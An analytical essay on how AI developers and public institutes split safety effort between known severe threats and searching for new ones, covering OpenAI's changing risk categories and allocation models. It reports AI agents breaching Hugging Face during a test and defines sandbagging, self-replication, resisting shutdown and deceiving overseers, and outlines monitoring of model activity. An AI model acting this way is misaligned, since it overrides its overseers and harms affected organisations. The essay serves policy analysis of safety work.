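# Dividing AI safety effort between known severe threats and the search for new ones

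## The question and the two positions

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also run tests. Much of this work focuses on a short list of known threats: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and autonomy threats, meaning severe harm from AI systems that act outside human control or automate their own development. Some of it looks for harms that are not on any list. One side thinks the known threats account for most of the danger and should get nearly all the effort. The other thinks a substantial share should go to looking for new ones.

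### What there is to divide

Staff numbers limit safety work, and expert time limits it more, because a biological test needs people who know which laboratory steps defeat beginners, and a cyber test needs people who break into networks professionally. Computing power and time before release are also limited. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that training a model to the current standard for refusing harmful requests usually takes over a million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips on which AI models run). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that regulators or industry standards could set a minimum testing period, since otherwise the launch date determines how much testing happens.

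Developers make the most important of these choices, because their researchers know a model's design and have access that outsiders lack. Public institutes choose what to test for in the models they have access to. Foundations and government grant programmes decide which outside research happens.

### Frameworks, commitments and tests

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. A tracked category is a type of risk with such thresholds and regular tests. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, for instance, had a threshold for models that significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar. OpenAI has since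 changed its list of tracked categories.

The frameworks are built on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model reaches capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays release or further training until it is. His worked example is a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and Karnofsky suggests setting the threshold at a better than 10 percent chance of success. Once a model can do that, its developer may release it only in forms that reliably prevent determined users from getting the advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained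 model). The appeal is partly political, since people who disagree about whether the capability will arrive next year or never can sign the same commitment, which requires little beyond testing until it does.

The commitment is useless without a way to tell whether a model has reached X. Targeted testing measures a capability or behaviour named in advance. In a demanding version for weapons, researchers recruit people without relevant training and set them laboratory tasks as hard as the hard parts of making a weapon, but with a harmless microbe. Half of them get the model, and the difference in performance between the two groups is the model's uplift. Such trials are slow and expensive, so most testing in 2024 used question sets instead. A low score was reassuring, since a model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to coach anyone through the work, but a high score was much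 weaker evidence that a model could do so.

Open-ended search is testing or monitoring that looks for harmful behaviour without specifying it in advance. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to monitor the inputs and outputs of a newly released model for behaviour that nobody had planned for, and to write new tests for whatever they find. Open-ended search therefore identifies new targets for targeted testing, but the two compete for the same staff and time.

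### The case for concentration

In premise form the argument runs:

1. A few threats carry most of the expected harm.
2. Those threats are near.
3. Testers can measure them.
4. Effort spent on anything else thins out the work on them.

Expected harm is the probability of each outcome times the size of its harm, summed over all outcomes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe counts as much as a certain loss of a billion dollars, so this side can defend spending most of a budget on events that have never happened.

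Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to pick the few threats by explicit criteria. He looked for capabilities that had a plausible path to harm, could not be countered with cheap fixes, could be tested for, and might emerge fairly soon. Each also had to carry a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud could fail these criteria, because banks might respond to early incidents with better detection and limit the losses. Six capabilities met the criteria. Four were helping a novice make a basic chemical or biological weapon, helping a modest state programme make an advanced one, raising a middling state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. The other two were making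 professional persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

The evidence for these six threats is uneven, as Karnofsky acknowledges. For biology he can point to covid-19, which cost trillions of dollars in lost output. For cyber his benchmark is NotPetya, a 2017 attack that did an estimated $10 billion in damage, and he judges the case for very high damages to be probably weaker for cyber than for some of the other threats. He gives no figure for persuasion and calls the gravest dangers from automated AI research speculative. Showing that the listed threats carry *most* of the expected harm would also require some estimate of the harm from everything else, which a short list doesn't contain.

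The premise that these threats are near has gained the most support since then. In September 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks of this kind. Models now outscore PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical skills relevant to misuse. Casper sees credible risks of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He describes the strongest current models as superhumanly good at persistent cyberattacks, and he expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, to catch up about six months later. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Dario Amodei's worry that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. This is a worry rather than a measurement, and as head of Anthropic, Amodei sees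 unreleased models but also has an interest in how the company is perceived.

Casper is less certain about biology and chemistry, where researchers publish less and no major incident has occurred. The case that biological weapons could do enormous damage is the strongest, but there is less evidence that this threat is near. Cyberattacks are plainly near, but there is a weaker case that they could do enormous damage, at least on Karnofsky's 2024 reading.

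This side is stronger on measurement. Karnofsky pairs each capability with a "limit eval", the hardest test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For cyber operations, he would give the model to people with the skills of a mid-level state programme and have them attack cooperating organisations. For weapons, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A model's failure on a well-made test of this kind is informative, but when an open-ended search finds nothing, it is unclear whether there was anything to find.

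The dilution premise follows from what such tests require. A laboratory trial with too few participants or experts may produce no useful answer, so cutting its budget by a fifth can reduce its value by much more than a fifth. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer adds a reason to think that concentrating on known threats sacrifices less than it seems to, because many threats call for the same safeguards, and strong security for model weights would plausibly help against risks that nobody has thought of. That argument is good when the harm requires someone to steal the model, but it doesn't apply to harm from the model's ordinary, approved use.

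Two recent works bear on whether the important harms can be foreseen. In October 2026 Casper and colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a failure has happened and work back to its causes. This one traces how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. In his interview Casper defines a major event as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and says that people can predict the ways it might happen "without too much difficulty". He says it will be biological, chemical or cyber, and will probably involve either an open-weight model or a badly safeguarded closed one. He may well be right, but the exercise starts from the assumption of a terrorist attack, and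 Casper says they picked one of the more dramatic scenarios on purpose. Even a good forecast of what AI-enabled terrorism will look like would not help predict whether the next great harm from AI will be terrorism.

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe, make the broader claim that new risks usually look much more like old ones than people acknowledge. They say the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 used methods that human hackers have often used for decades. Neither writer claims expertise in AI. They are also awkward allies for this side, because they think the field has given too much attention to AI systems with aims of their own and too little to people who misuse AI, which amounts to moving autonomy threats well down the list.

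### The case for exploration

Supporters of the opposing position also measure threats by expected harm, but they do not trust the list of known threats. They argue that nobody had listed the worst harms of past technologies in advance, often citing the damage that refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer. They add that the people who write such lists share blind spots, and that nobody can build a test for a threat until somebody names it. On this view, a developer that puts all its effort into targeted testing will learn a great deal about known dangers and very little about the rest.

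Karnofsky's account of his method is decent evidence for shared blind spots. He drew his list of threats from conversations with company teams, the US and UK institutes, and specialists who advise on dangerous-capability tests. He reports that, to his knowledge, every major effort of this kind covers the same four domains or similar ones: chemical and biological weapons, cyber, persuasion, and autonomy. I expect readers to suspect that this overlap more likely comes from people comparing notes than from each group independently reaching the truth.

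 The same organisations recur in his acknowledgements, and he notes that the companies published their early thresholds without explaining how they had chosen them. Agreement among people who consult one another is weak evidence that a list is complete. (Karnofsky discloses that his spouse is the president of Anthropic.)

Whether a threat gets onto such a list depends partly on how harmful it is and partly on how easy it is to test. Karnofsky included persuasion, measured as votes changed per dollar, because experimenters know how to estimate that. He left other kinds of manipulation for later, noting that few evaluation plans tied them to particular risks.

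Some people who favour targeted testing support the point about naming. Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed tests for nine kinds of dangerous capability. But they listed "unknown threat models" among the method's limits, because nobody can easily anticipate every plausible pathway to extreme risk, especially when a highly capable model may find creative ways to reach its goals. As an example of a hidden ability, they cite GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform significantly better. They also warn that clean results can create false confidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that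 people miss. The experts who write the tests would then not know what to ask.

After the Hugging Face breach, Blanchette and Vaast argued in *Cyber attacks?* (September 2026) that finding and patching faults is reactive, and that adaptive agents will exploit tests in ways the designers did not expect. They want organisations to practise anticipatory thinking, a structured effort to foresee unlikely but high-impact failures, and to build it into testing and governance.

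The case for exploration also has weaknesses. Searchers' blind spots can keep them from recognising a harm even when a search turns it up. The premises also don't settle how much effort exploration should get, since "a real share" could mean 5 percent or 50. The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest, because Karnofsky himself concedes that risks "no one has thought of yet" might prove more important than today's, and calls for a formal exercise to map all plausible threats.

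### What "new risk" can mean

Much of the disagreement conflates three things, one of which is a new category of harm. A chatbot that reinforces the delusions of unwell users does damage that biological, cyber and autonomy thresholds would not measure. Such harm is unlisted, meaning that it falls in no tracked category, even if people have already thought of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names serious economic disruption alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but economic disruption is not among the known threats. If-then commitments may be structurally unsuited to such cases. Karnofsky says they suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents.

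A new route to a listed harm is a different case. Cyberattacks were on every major list before July 2026, but people at Hugging Face were surprised that a developer's own agents carried one out during a safety test. Blanchette and Vaast rightly treat the episode as a failure of anticipation, but a defender of concentrating on known threats can fairly reply that broader testing within the cyber and autonomy categories might have caught it.

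Finally, a listed harm can prove larger than expected. Karnofsky expressed doubts about cyber damage in 2024, and Casper's description of current models gives a reason to revisit the estimate, though capability alone doesn't establish the size of the loss. This kind of surprise supports deeper work on a known threat rather than open-ended search.

### Three questions of fact

The dispute depends first on how expected harm is distributed across outcomes. If a few enormous harms make up most of the total, tests that make them slightly less likely can be worth more than preventing many moderate harms.

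It also matters how much of the expected harm falls outside the tracked categories. This is separate from how the harm is spread across events, because a few giant events could cause almost all of it and still belong to none of those categories.

The remaining unknown is the marginal return on testing, which here means the harm that one more unit of effort would avert, given the effort already made. Even if known threats account for nine-tenths of the expected harm, the next month of staff time might do more good in open-ended search if targeted testing has already found most of what it can. Search could also be a poor use of that time, however large the unlisted harm, if the available methods seldom find it in time for anyone to act.

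## How developers and institutes divide the effort now

The best public evidence of how developers divide their testing is the list of risks they promise to test for. These lists do not show how much effort each risk gets, but a developer that promises to test every new model for a risk has to find people to do it before each release, which it does not have to do for unlisted risks. OpenAI's lists are the most useful to follow because the company has published several since 2023 and has explained many of the changes.

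### OpenAI's list from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI began by tracking four categories of risk in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023): cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Model autonomy covered AI systems that copy themselves, acquire resources or do AI research. The company planned to rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and to release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

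OpenAI chose the four categories by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and added a workstream for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. Its Preparedness team would follow new research and observed misuse, argue for new categories when warranted, and report monthly to the company's leaders and board.

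Formally, this made a team responsible for open-ended search and created a way to add new risks to the list. But the same team also had to design and run the tests for the four named risks, and OpenAI did not say how the team should divide its time between the two jobs.

OpenAI filled a sample scorecard with invented results to show the format. It listed four measures for cyber, three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, nine for persuasion and five for autonomy. It also rated unknown unknowns "low" but listed no measure for them, which may reflect the difficulty of measuring threats that no one has identified.

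In April 2025 the company cut the tracked categories to three. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It also introduced "research categories", for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but did not meet the conditions for tracking. There were five of these:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
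- sandbagging, which means performing worse on a safety test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and acquire resources
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving overseers or hiding weaknesses in safety code
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Persuasion went onto neither list, and the workstream for unknown unknowns disappeared.

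The difference between tracked and research categories affects how staff spend their time. Under the 2025 rules, every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release goes through automated tests for the tracked categories. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can then request a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. For the research categories, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm might happen, develop better ways of measuring the capability, and share summaries "where feasible". None of this work has to be finished before a launch, so it is easier to postpone when time is short.

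| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026, for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Listed, without tiers of their own |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with risk tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, under autonomy | Tracked | Listed, under loss of control |
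| Other autonomy threats | Tracked, under autonomy | Research categories | Listed, with exploratory tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | On neither list | Listed, without tiers |
| Risks nobody has identified | Separate workstream | No workstream | No workstream |

### The five conditions for tracking

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these conditions:

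1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost and with the same actors, using the tools of about 2021.
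5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The plausibility condition is enough to exclude any harm that nobody has described. The net-new condition excludes harms that people already cause with ordinary software, although its wording about scale and cost allows an old harm that AI makes far cheaper. The measurability condition and the last condition affect the list more, because they can exclude harms that everyone agrees are serious.

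Nuclear weapons show how the measurability condition works. OpenAI explains that much of the expertise needed to build them is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. That is a sensible reason for a private company not to run the tests, but it doesn't affect how much harm a nuclear weapon would do.

Sandbagging is hard to measure for a different reason. A reassuringly low score could mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it is hiding it. OpenAI's approach is to try to draw out any hidden ability or, if that fails, to assume a cautious upper bound on it.

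Measurement is also hard when the harm depends on what happens to users over months. Testers can count how often a chatbot agrees with a delusional statement, but they would find it much harder to estimate from that count how many people the chatbot will make seriously ill, because that depends on who uses it, for how long, and who else is looking after them.

Persuasion seems to have met the measurability criterion, since it had more sample measures than any other risk in 2023. OpenAI says only that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria and that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the criteria and concluded that only the last one could explain why OpenAI removed persuasion.

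That last condition is reasonable because a test before release is less valuable if people can notice and repair the harm afterward. Mowshowitz accepts this but objects that a persuasive model may talk people out of repairing the harm it causes. In 2023 OpenAI defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and a model with that ability could presumably convince its testers that it lacked it. His objection is strong for such a model but weaker for ordinary influence operations, which OpenAI already investigates and disrupts while they are running.

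A more general weakness of the condition is that it tests whether a remedy is feasible but not whether anyone will apply it in time, which also affects the expected harm. Suppose a slow harm would cost $500 billion if nobody responded and $50 billion if governments responded well, and there is an 80 percent chance that they respond well. The expected harm is 0.8 × $50 billion + 0.2 × $500 billion, or $140 billion, yet the harm fails the condition because a feasible remedy exists. The economic disruption that Amodei worries about could easily be of this kind.

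OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape the five conditions, and Mowshowitz traces the last condition to Meta. This is more evidence that developers' lists are similar partly because developers read each other's frameworks.

### Should unknown threats have a category?

Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI dropped the workstream for unknown unknowns. He says OpenAI will now revise the framework once a threat becomes known. He thinks the point of the old category was to treat unknown threats as a danger before anyone had identified them. Another critic of the 2025 framework was glad that OpenAI dropped the category, arguing that it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

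The public record mostly supports the charge that OpenAI ignored its workstream on unknown unknowns. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* points to the test findings OpenAI had published for GPT-4o, o1 and four other releases. On the scorecards for GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI rated the four named categories but included no row for unknown unknowns. It said the 2025 revision drew on its own analysis of how harms might happen, outside consultations, published research and other companies' frameworks, but did not mention the workstream. The team may have done more in its internal monthly reports.

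Parts of the category may have made sense, but the rating was a poor idea. Mowshowitz had scored an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, at 2.2 for unknown unknowns on a scale where 1 is low and 4 is critical, higher than his score for any of the named risks. That may have been a reasonable judgment about how much could go wrong with a capable model. But it is hard to think of a test result that would have moved the score to 3, and a company under pressure to launch will not delay a model for long over a score that isn't based on a test.

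The staff duty was a better idea than the rating, because a company can assign people to look through unusual behaviour without knowing what they will find. When OpenAI dropped the whole workstream, the loss of the rating mattered little, but the company also gave up its promise that a particular team would keep looking. The 2025 framework says OpenAI will update its categories periodically or when it learns "significant new information", but someone still has to find that information.

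The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 lends more support to another of Mowshowitz's complaints. He had strongly disliked OpenAI's decision to move long-range autonomy and autonomous replication down to research categories, because he thought both were arriving quickly. OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy in the same framework closely fits the breach, and its example was an undirected cyberattack. OpenAI had also warned that models able to get past its sandboxes (the sealed environments where it runs them) could compromise its ability to track every other risk. The danger was therefore on OpenAI's research list, but OpenAI didn't have to test every new model for it. Nobody can say whether tracking it would have prevented the breach.

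### What legal requirements added

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, in a separate document for regulators. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four "systemic risks": cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

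It also sets a much lower threshold for severity. The risks it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the 2025 framework started at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The lower figures are close to those Casper uses to define a major AI-enabled terrorist event. The definition still covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, so the document does not require OpenAI to prepare for a harm that nobody could foresee.

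Listing manipulation as a risk did not lead to much testing for it, at least on paper, so counting the listed risks would overstate the amount of testing. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but it says its approach to manipulation is still "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release. That argument has some force, because an influence operation involves many accounts and an audience, and a test of the model alone would miss most of what makes the operation succeed or fail.

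When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The new framework, which is for regulators, therefore lists manipulation as a systemic risk, but the Preparedness Framework does not include it.

The EU Code goes further than OpenAI's list. Developers who sign it must assess the same four risks and follow a process for identifying others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When they evaluate a model for a systemic risk, they must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. This requirement to search is limited because the testing takes place within the assessment of a risk the developer has already identified. The Code also doesn't specify how much of this testing is needed. OpenAI's public summary lists only the four risks that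 the Code requires. It mentions red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and monitoring after release, but describes no separate programme of open-ended testing.

Other developers' lists have differed mostly over borderline categories. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, Mowshowitz noted that similar frameworks at other laboratories lacked it too. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. During 2025, Anthropic set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and treated cyber operations as an area to investigate. The same harm could therefore be tracked at one company and unlisted at another in the same month, even though it was equally dangerous at both.

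In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published a paper scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria for good risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent to about a third of the available marks, and most companies scored close to zero on identifying unknown risks. This is the best evidence that the gap extends beyond OpenAI. But the researchers rated published frameworks, so a company that searched carefully and wrote nothing about it would also score close to zero.

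### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In August 2026 OpenAI said it would change its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI used milder language in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release, and that it needed a broader approach than the current framework offered.

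OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its framework by mid-November. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the old thresholds to rate the company's Astra model as critical for cyber capability, and referred readers to the April 2025 update. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 include no new framework. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current safeguards during research, internal use and public release but does not give a new list of risks.

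The changes OpenAI has described so far mainly address known threats. Before the breach, it mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. For models above a certain capability, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

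The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI named all of these in advance, so this is mostly targeted work on cyber and autonomy threats. It could still turn up something unexpected, because the investigators examine the full sequence of a model's activity.

### Public institutes

In 2025, governments shifted the remits of the two best-known institutes toward known threats. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

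In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told the new centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess AI systems from foreign rivals.

The word "demonstrable" could have much the same effect as OpenAI's measurability condition, because staff can more easily justify work on a risk they already know how to demonstrate than a search that may find nothing. The British change is more mixed. The institute's new name suggests a narrower job, but its remit is now broader than OpenAI's list in one respect, because it includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which are not tracked categories in OpenAI's framework. A remit also does not determine how many people work on each part of it, and an institute can run open-ended tests as security work.

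### Money and staff

None of these documents gives the share of money or staff that goes to known threats. The number of categories is a poor substitute, because a laboratory study of biological uplift may cost far more than an automated test of persuasion. Frameworks also leave out much safety work. OpenAI says its wider safety measures cover many harms below the severity bar, and that it studies emotional well-being and investigates influence operations outside the Preparedness Framework. In October 2026 its *Safety* page carried posts on new protections for teenagers and on deceptive "false front" operations. An estimate based only on the framework would omit this work and overstate how much OpenAI concentrates on known threats.

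Monitoring is also hard to classify, because the same staff and software may catch both known kinds of attack and unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. Even a developer that wanted to publish how it divides its effort would have to decide where to count that staff and software.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (running a model) that it monitors, though it says the figure varies a great deal between kinds of work. This is a lot of computing power for a single safeguard, and it suggests that a developer will commit substantial resources to a known threat after a serious incident. The figure can't be converted into a share of the safety budget, because OpenAI does not say how much inference it monitors or what it spends on anything else.

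## What allocation theory says about the split

The general rule for dividing a fixed budget is to put each unit of effort where it averts the most harm, given the effort already there. Suppose one more week of targeted testing would avert 3 units of harm, and one more week of open-ended search would avert 5. Moving a week from testing to search would then avert 2 more units of harm. Each further move gains less, because searchers make the easiest discoveries first and testers cut their least valuable tests first. Moving weeks stops helping when the last week of each averts the same amount of harm, or when testing has no weeks left.

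Under this rule, a large share of the harm does not by itself justify a large share of the effort, since even the largest threat deserves no testing if no result would change what anyone does. Supporters of concentration therefore have to show both that known threats account for most of the harm and that testing reduces it. Supporters of exploration likewise have to show that searching for new threats reduces the harm from them.

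### A worked split

A simple model makes the rule concrete. Let H be the expected harm at stake in some area, x the effort spent on it and a the productivity of that effort. The harm averted is

H(1 − e^(−ax))

where e is about 2.718. If a is 0.5, each unit of effort removes about 39 percent of whatever harm remains. The first unit removes 39 percent of the total, the second removes 39 percent of the other 61 percent, and so on. The marginal return is H × a × e^(−ax), which starts at H × a and falls as effort accumulates.

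The curve comes from search theory, which the US Navy developed during the Second World War to hunt submarines. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, describes it as one of the most common ways to model the chance of detecting a target. In his account, the best plan searches first where the "rate of return" is highest, and adds other places once the return has fallen to their level. Hong's searcher is looking for one target in one place, while AI can cause many harms at once, but the same arithmetic applies if expected harm replaces probability.

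For illustration, suppose known threats hold 90 units of harm and unlisted harms hold 10, and a is 0.5 for known threats. All of these numbers are invented. The best splits are:

| Budget | Productivity of exploration | Effort on known threats | Effort on exploration | Harm averted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 95.1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 89.5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 82.6 |
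| 20 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 93.3 |

If effort is equally productive on known threats and on exploration, exploration gets 28 percent of it, although unlisted harms make up only 10 percent of the total. This is because 7.2 units of effort remove about 97 percent of the harm from known threats, leaving 2.5 units of harm, and the other 2.8 units of effort reduce unlisted harm to the same level. Dividing effort 9 to 1, in proportion to harm, would avert 92.9 units of harm instead of 95.1, and putting all of it into known threats would avert 89.4.

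If exploration is one-tenth as productive as work on known threats, it gets 0.9 of the 10 units of effort. This share overstates exploration's value, because a developer that skipped it would avert only about 0.1 fewer units of harm. On these numbers, supporters of concentrating on known threats would be right in practice.

With a budget of 5 and the same low productivity, everything should go to known threats. The general condition for this, with K for known threats, E for exploration and B for the whole budget, is

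H_K a_K e^(−a_K B) ≥ H_E a_E

The left side is the return on the last unit of effort when known threats get the whole budget, here 90 × 0.5 × e^(−2.5), or about 3.7. The right side is the return on the first unit of exploration, 10 × 0.05, or 0.5. The condition holds until the budget reaches about 9. A small institute and a rich developer could therefore agree on all the facts and still be right to divide their effort differently.

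Above a budget of 9, exploration gets ten of every eleven extra units because its returns, though low at first, fall ten times more slowly than those from work on known threats. It therefore gets half of a budget of 20. If productivity is the same everywhere, extra effort spreads evenly over the area already being searched. Hong's *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves this for a continuous search area. In the illustration with equal productivity, exploration gets nothing until the budget reaches 4.4, then half of every extra unit.

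### How far the illustration can be trusted

The even split at a budget of 20 rests on the generous assumption that enough targeted testing can remove nearly all the harm from known threats. Suppose testing can remove at most half, because some attackers will use models whose developers run no tests. Then H for known threats should be 45, since only preventable harm counts. With equal productivity and a budget of 10, the amount for known threats falls from 7.2 to 6.5, and the amount for the search rises from 2.8 to 3.5. Someone who doubts that testing can do much about bioterrorism therefore has a reason to spend less on testing for it, however much harm bioterrorism might do. Unlisted harms need the same correction, because some will be impossible to prevent even after someone finds them.

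The model also assumes that the first unit of effort is the most valuable, which is wrong for laboratory trials that need a minimum number of participants. The argument for concentrating effort to avoid diluting it is strongest for such trials, but it applies equally to exploration, because a search team also needs a minimum of staff and access before it can find much.

Even among curves with steadily falling returns, the best split depends on the curve. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort spent. Each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, and the marginal return at effort x is proportional to 1/x. If both kinds of work follow this curve with equal productivity, the best split is 9 to 1 at any budget,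 which matches the shares of harm. If exploration is ten times less productive, the best split is about 9.9 to 0.1.

The intuition that effort should match harm is correct if returns follow one plausible curve, the logarithm. Under that curve, some effort should always go to exploration, because the return on the first bit of effort is nearly infinite. This can't be literally true, and Cotton-Barratt offers the logarithm only as an approximation. Neither curve comes from data on AI testing.

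### When the benefits arrive

A good targeted test can prevent harm this year. Exploration usually has to find a threat first, and someone then has to build a safeguard. Suppose a unit of exploration has a 0.1 chance of finding a threat that does 4 units of harm a year, and developers can prevent half of that harm from next year onward. Over T years the unit of exploration is worth

0.1 × 2 × (T − 1) = 0.2(T − 1)

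Suppose a unit of targeted testing averts 0.5 units of harm this year and none later. Exploration averts more once the time horizon T exceeds 3.5 years. It averts 0.6 units over four years and 1.8 over ten.

This comparison favours exploration because it assumes that only exploration has lasting benefits. If a targeted test leads to a safeguard that averts 0.5 units every year, it is worth 0.5T, and exploration never catches up. If half the benefit of testing wears off each year as new models make old tests obsolete, the total benefit of testing approaches 1 unit, and exploration passes it in the sixth year. But if the safeguard against a newly found threat also loses half its value each year, the total benefit of exploration never reaches 0.4 units. The argument from patience therefore works only if fixes for newly found threats last longer than fixes for known ones, and there is no obvious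 reason why they should.

The case for concentrating on a known threat is stronger if it is likely to cause a catastrophe in the next year or two, because targeted testing this year then averts more harm. Raising the one-year benefit of testing from 0.5 units to 1.5 moves the break-even point from 3.5 years to 8.5. The time horizon T is also short if the catastrophe would eliminate the later benefits of exploration, or if AI changes so quickly that discoveries about today's models soon stop mattering.

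Cotton-Barratt argues more generally for working on risks that may come early. Only people working now can reduce these risks, while many others will have time to work on later ones. Current effort is therefore a larger share of the total work on early risks, and because returns diminish, each unit of it does more. People also know better what will help against a risk that is close. He applied this to AI in two models, comparing safety work for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with work for human-level AI that arrives in the 50 years after that.

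The model that counts only the direct value of the work multiplies three ratios, which people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were asked to guess. The median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the late one, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. The product is 3.3, so work on the early problem came out about three times as valuable, although early arrival was much less likely. Under the alternative assumption that work done today attracts more work later, work on the late problem came out about one and a half times as valuable. The guesses varied widely, and those for the ratio of total work ran from 1.4 to 30.

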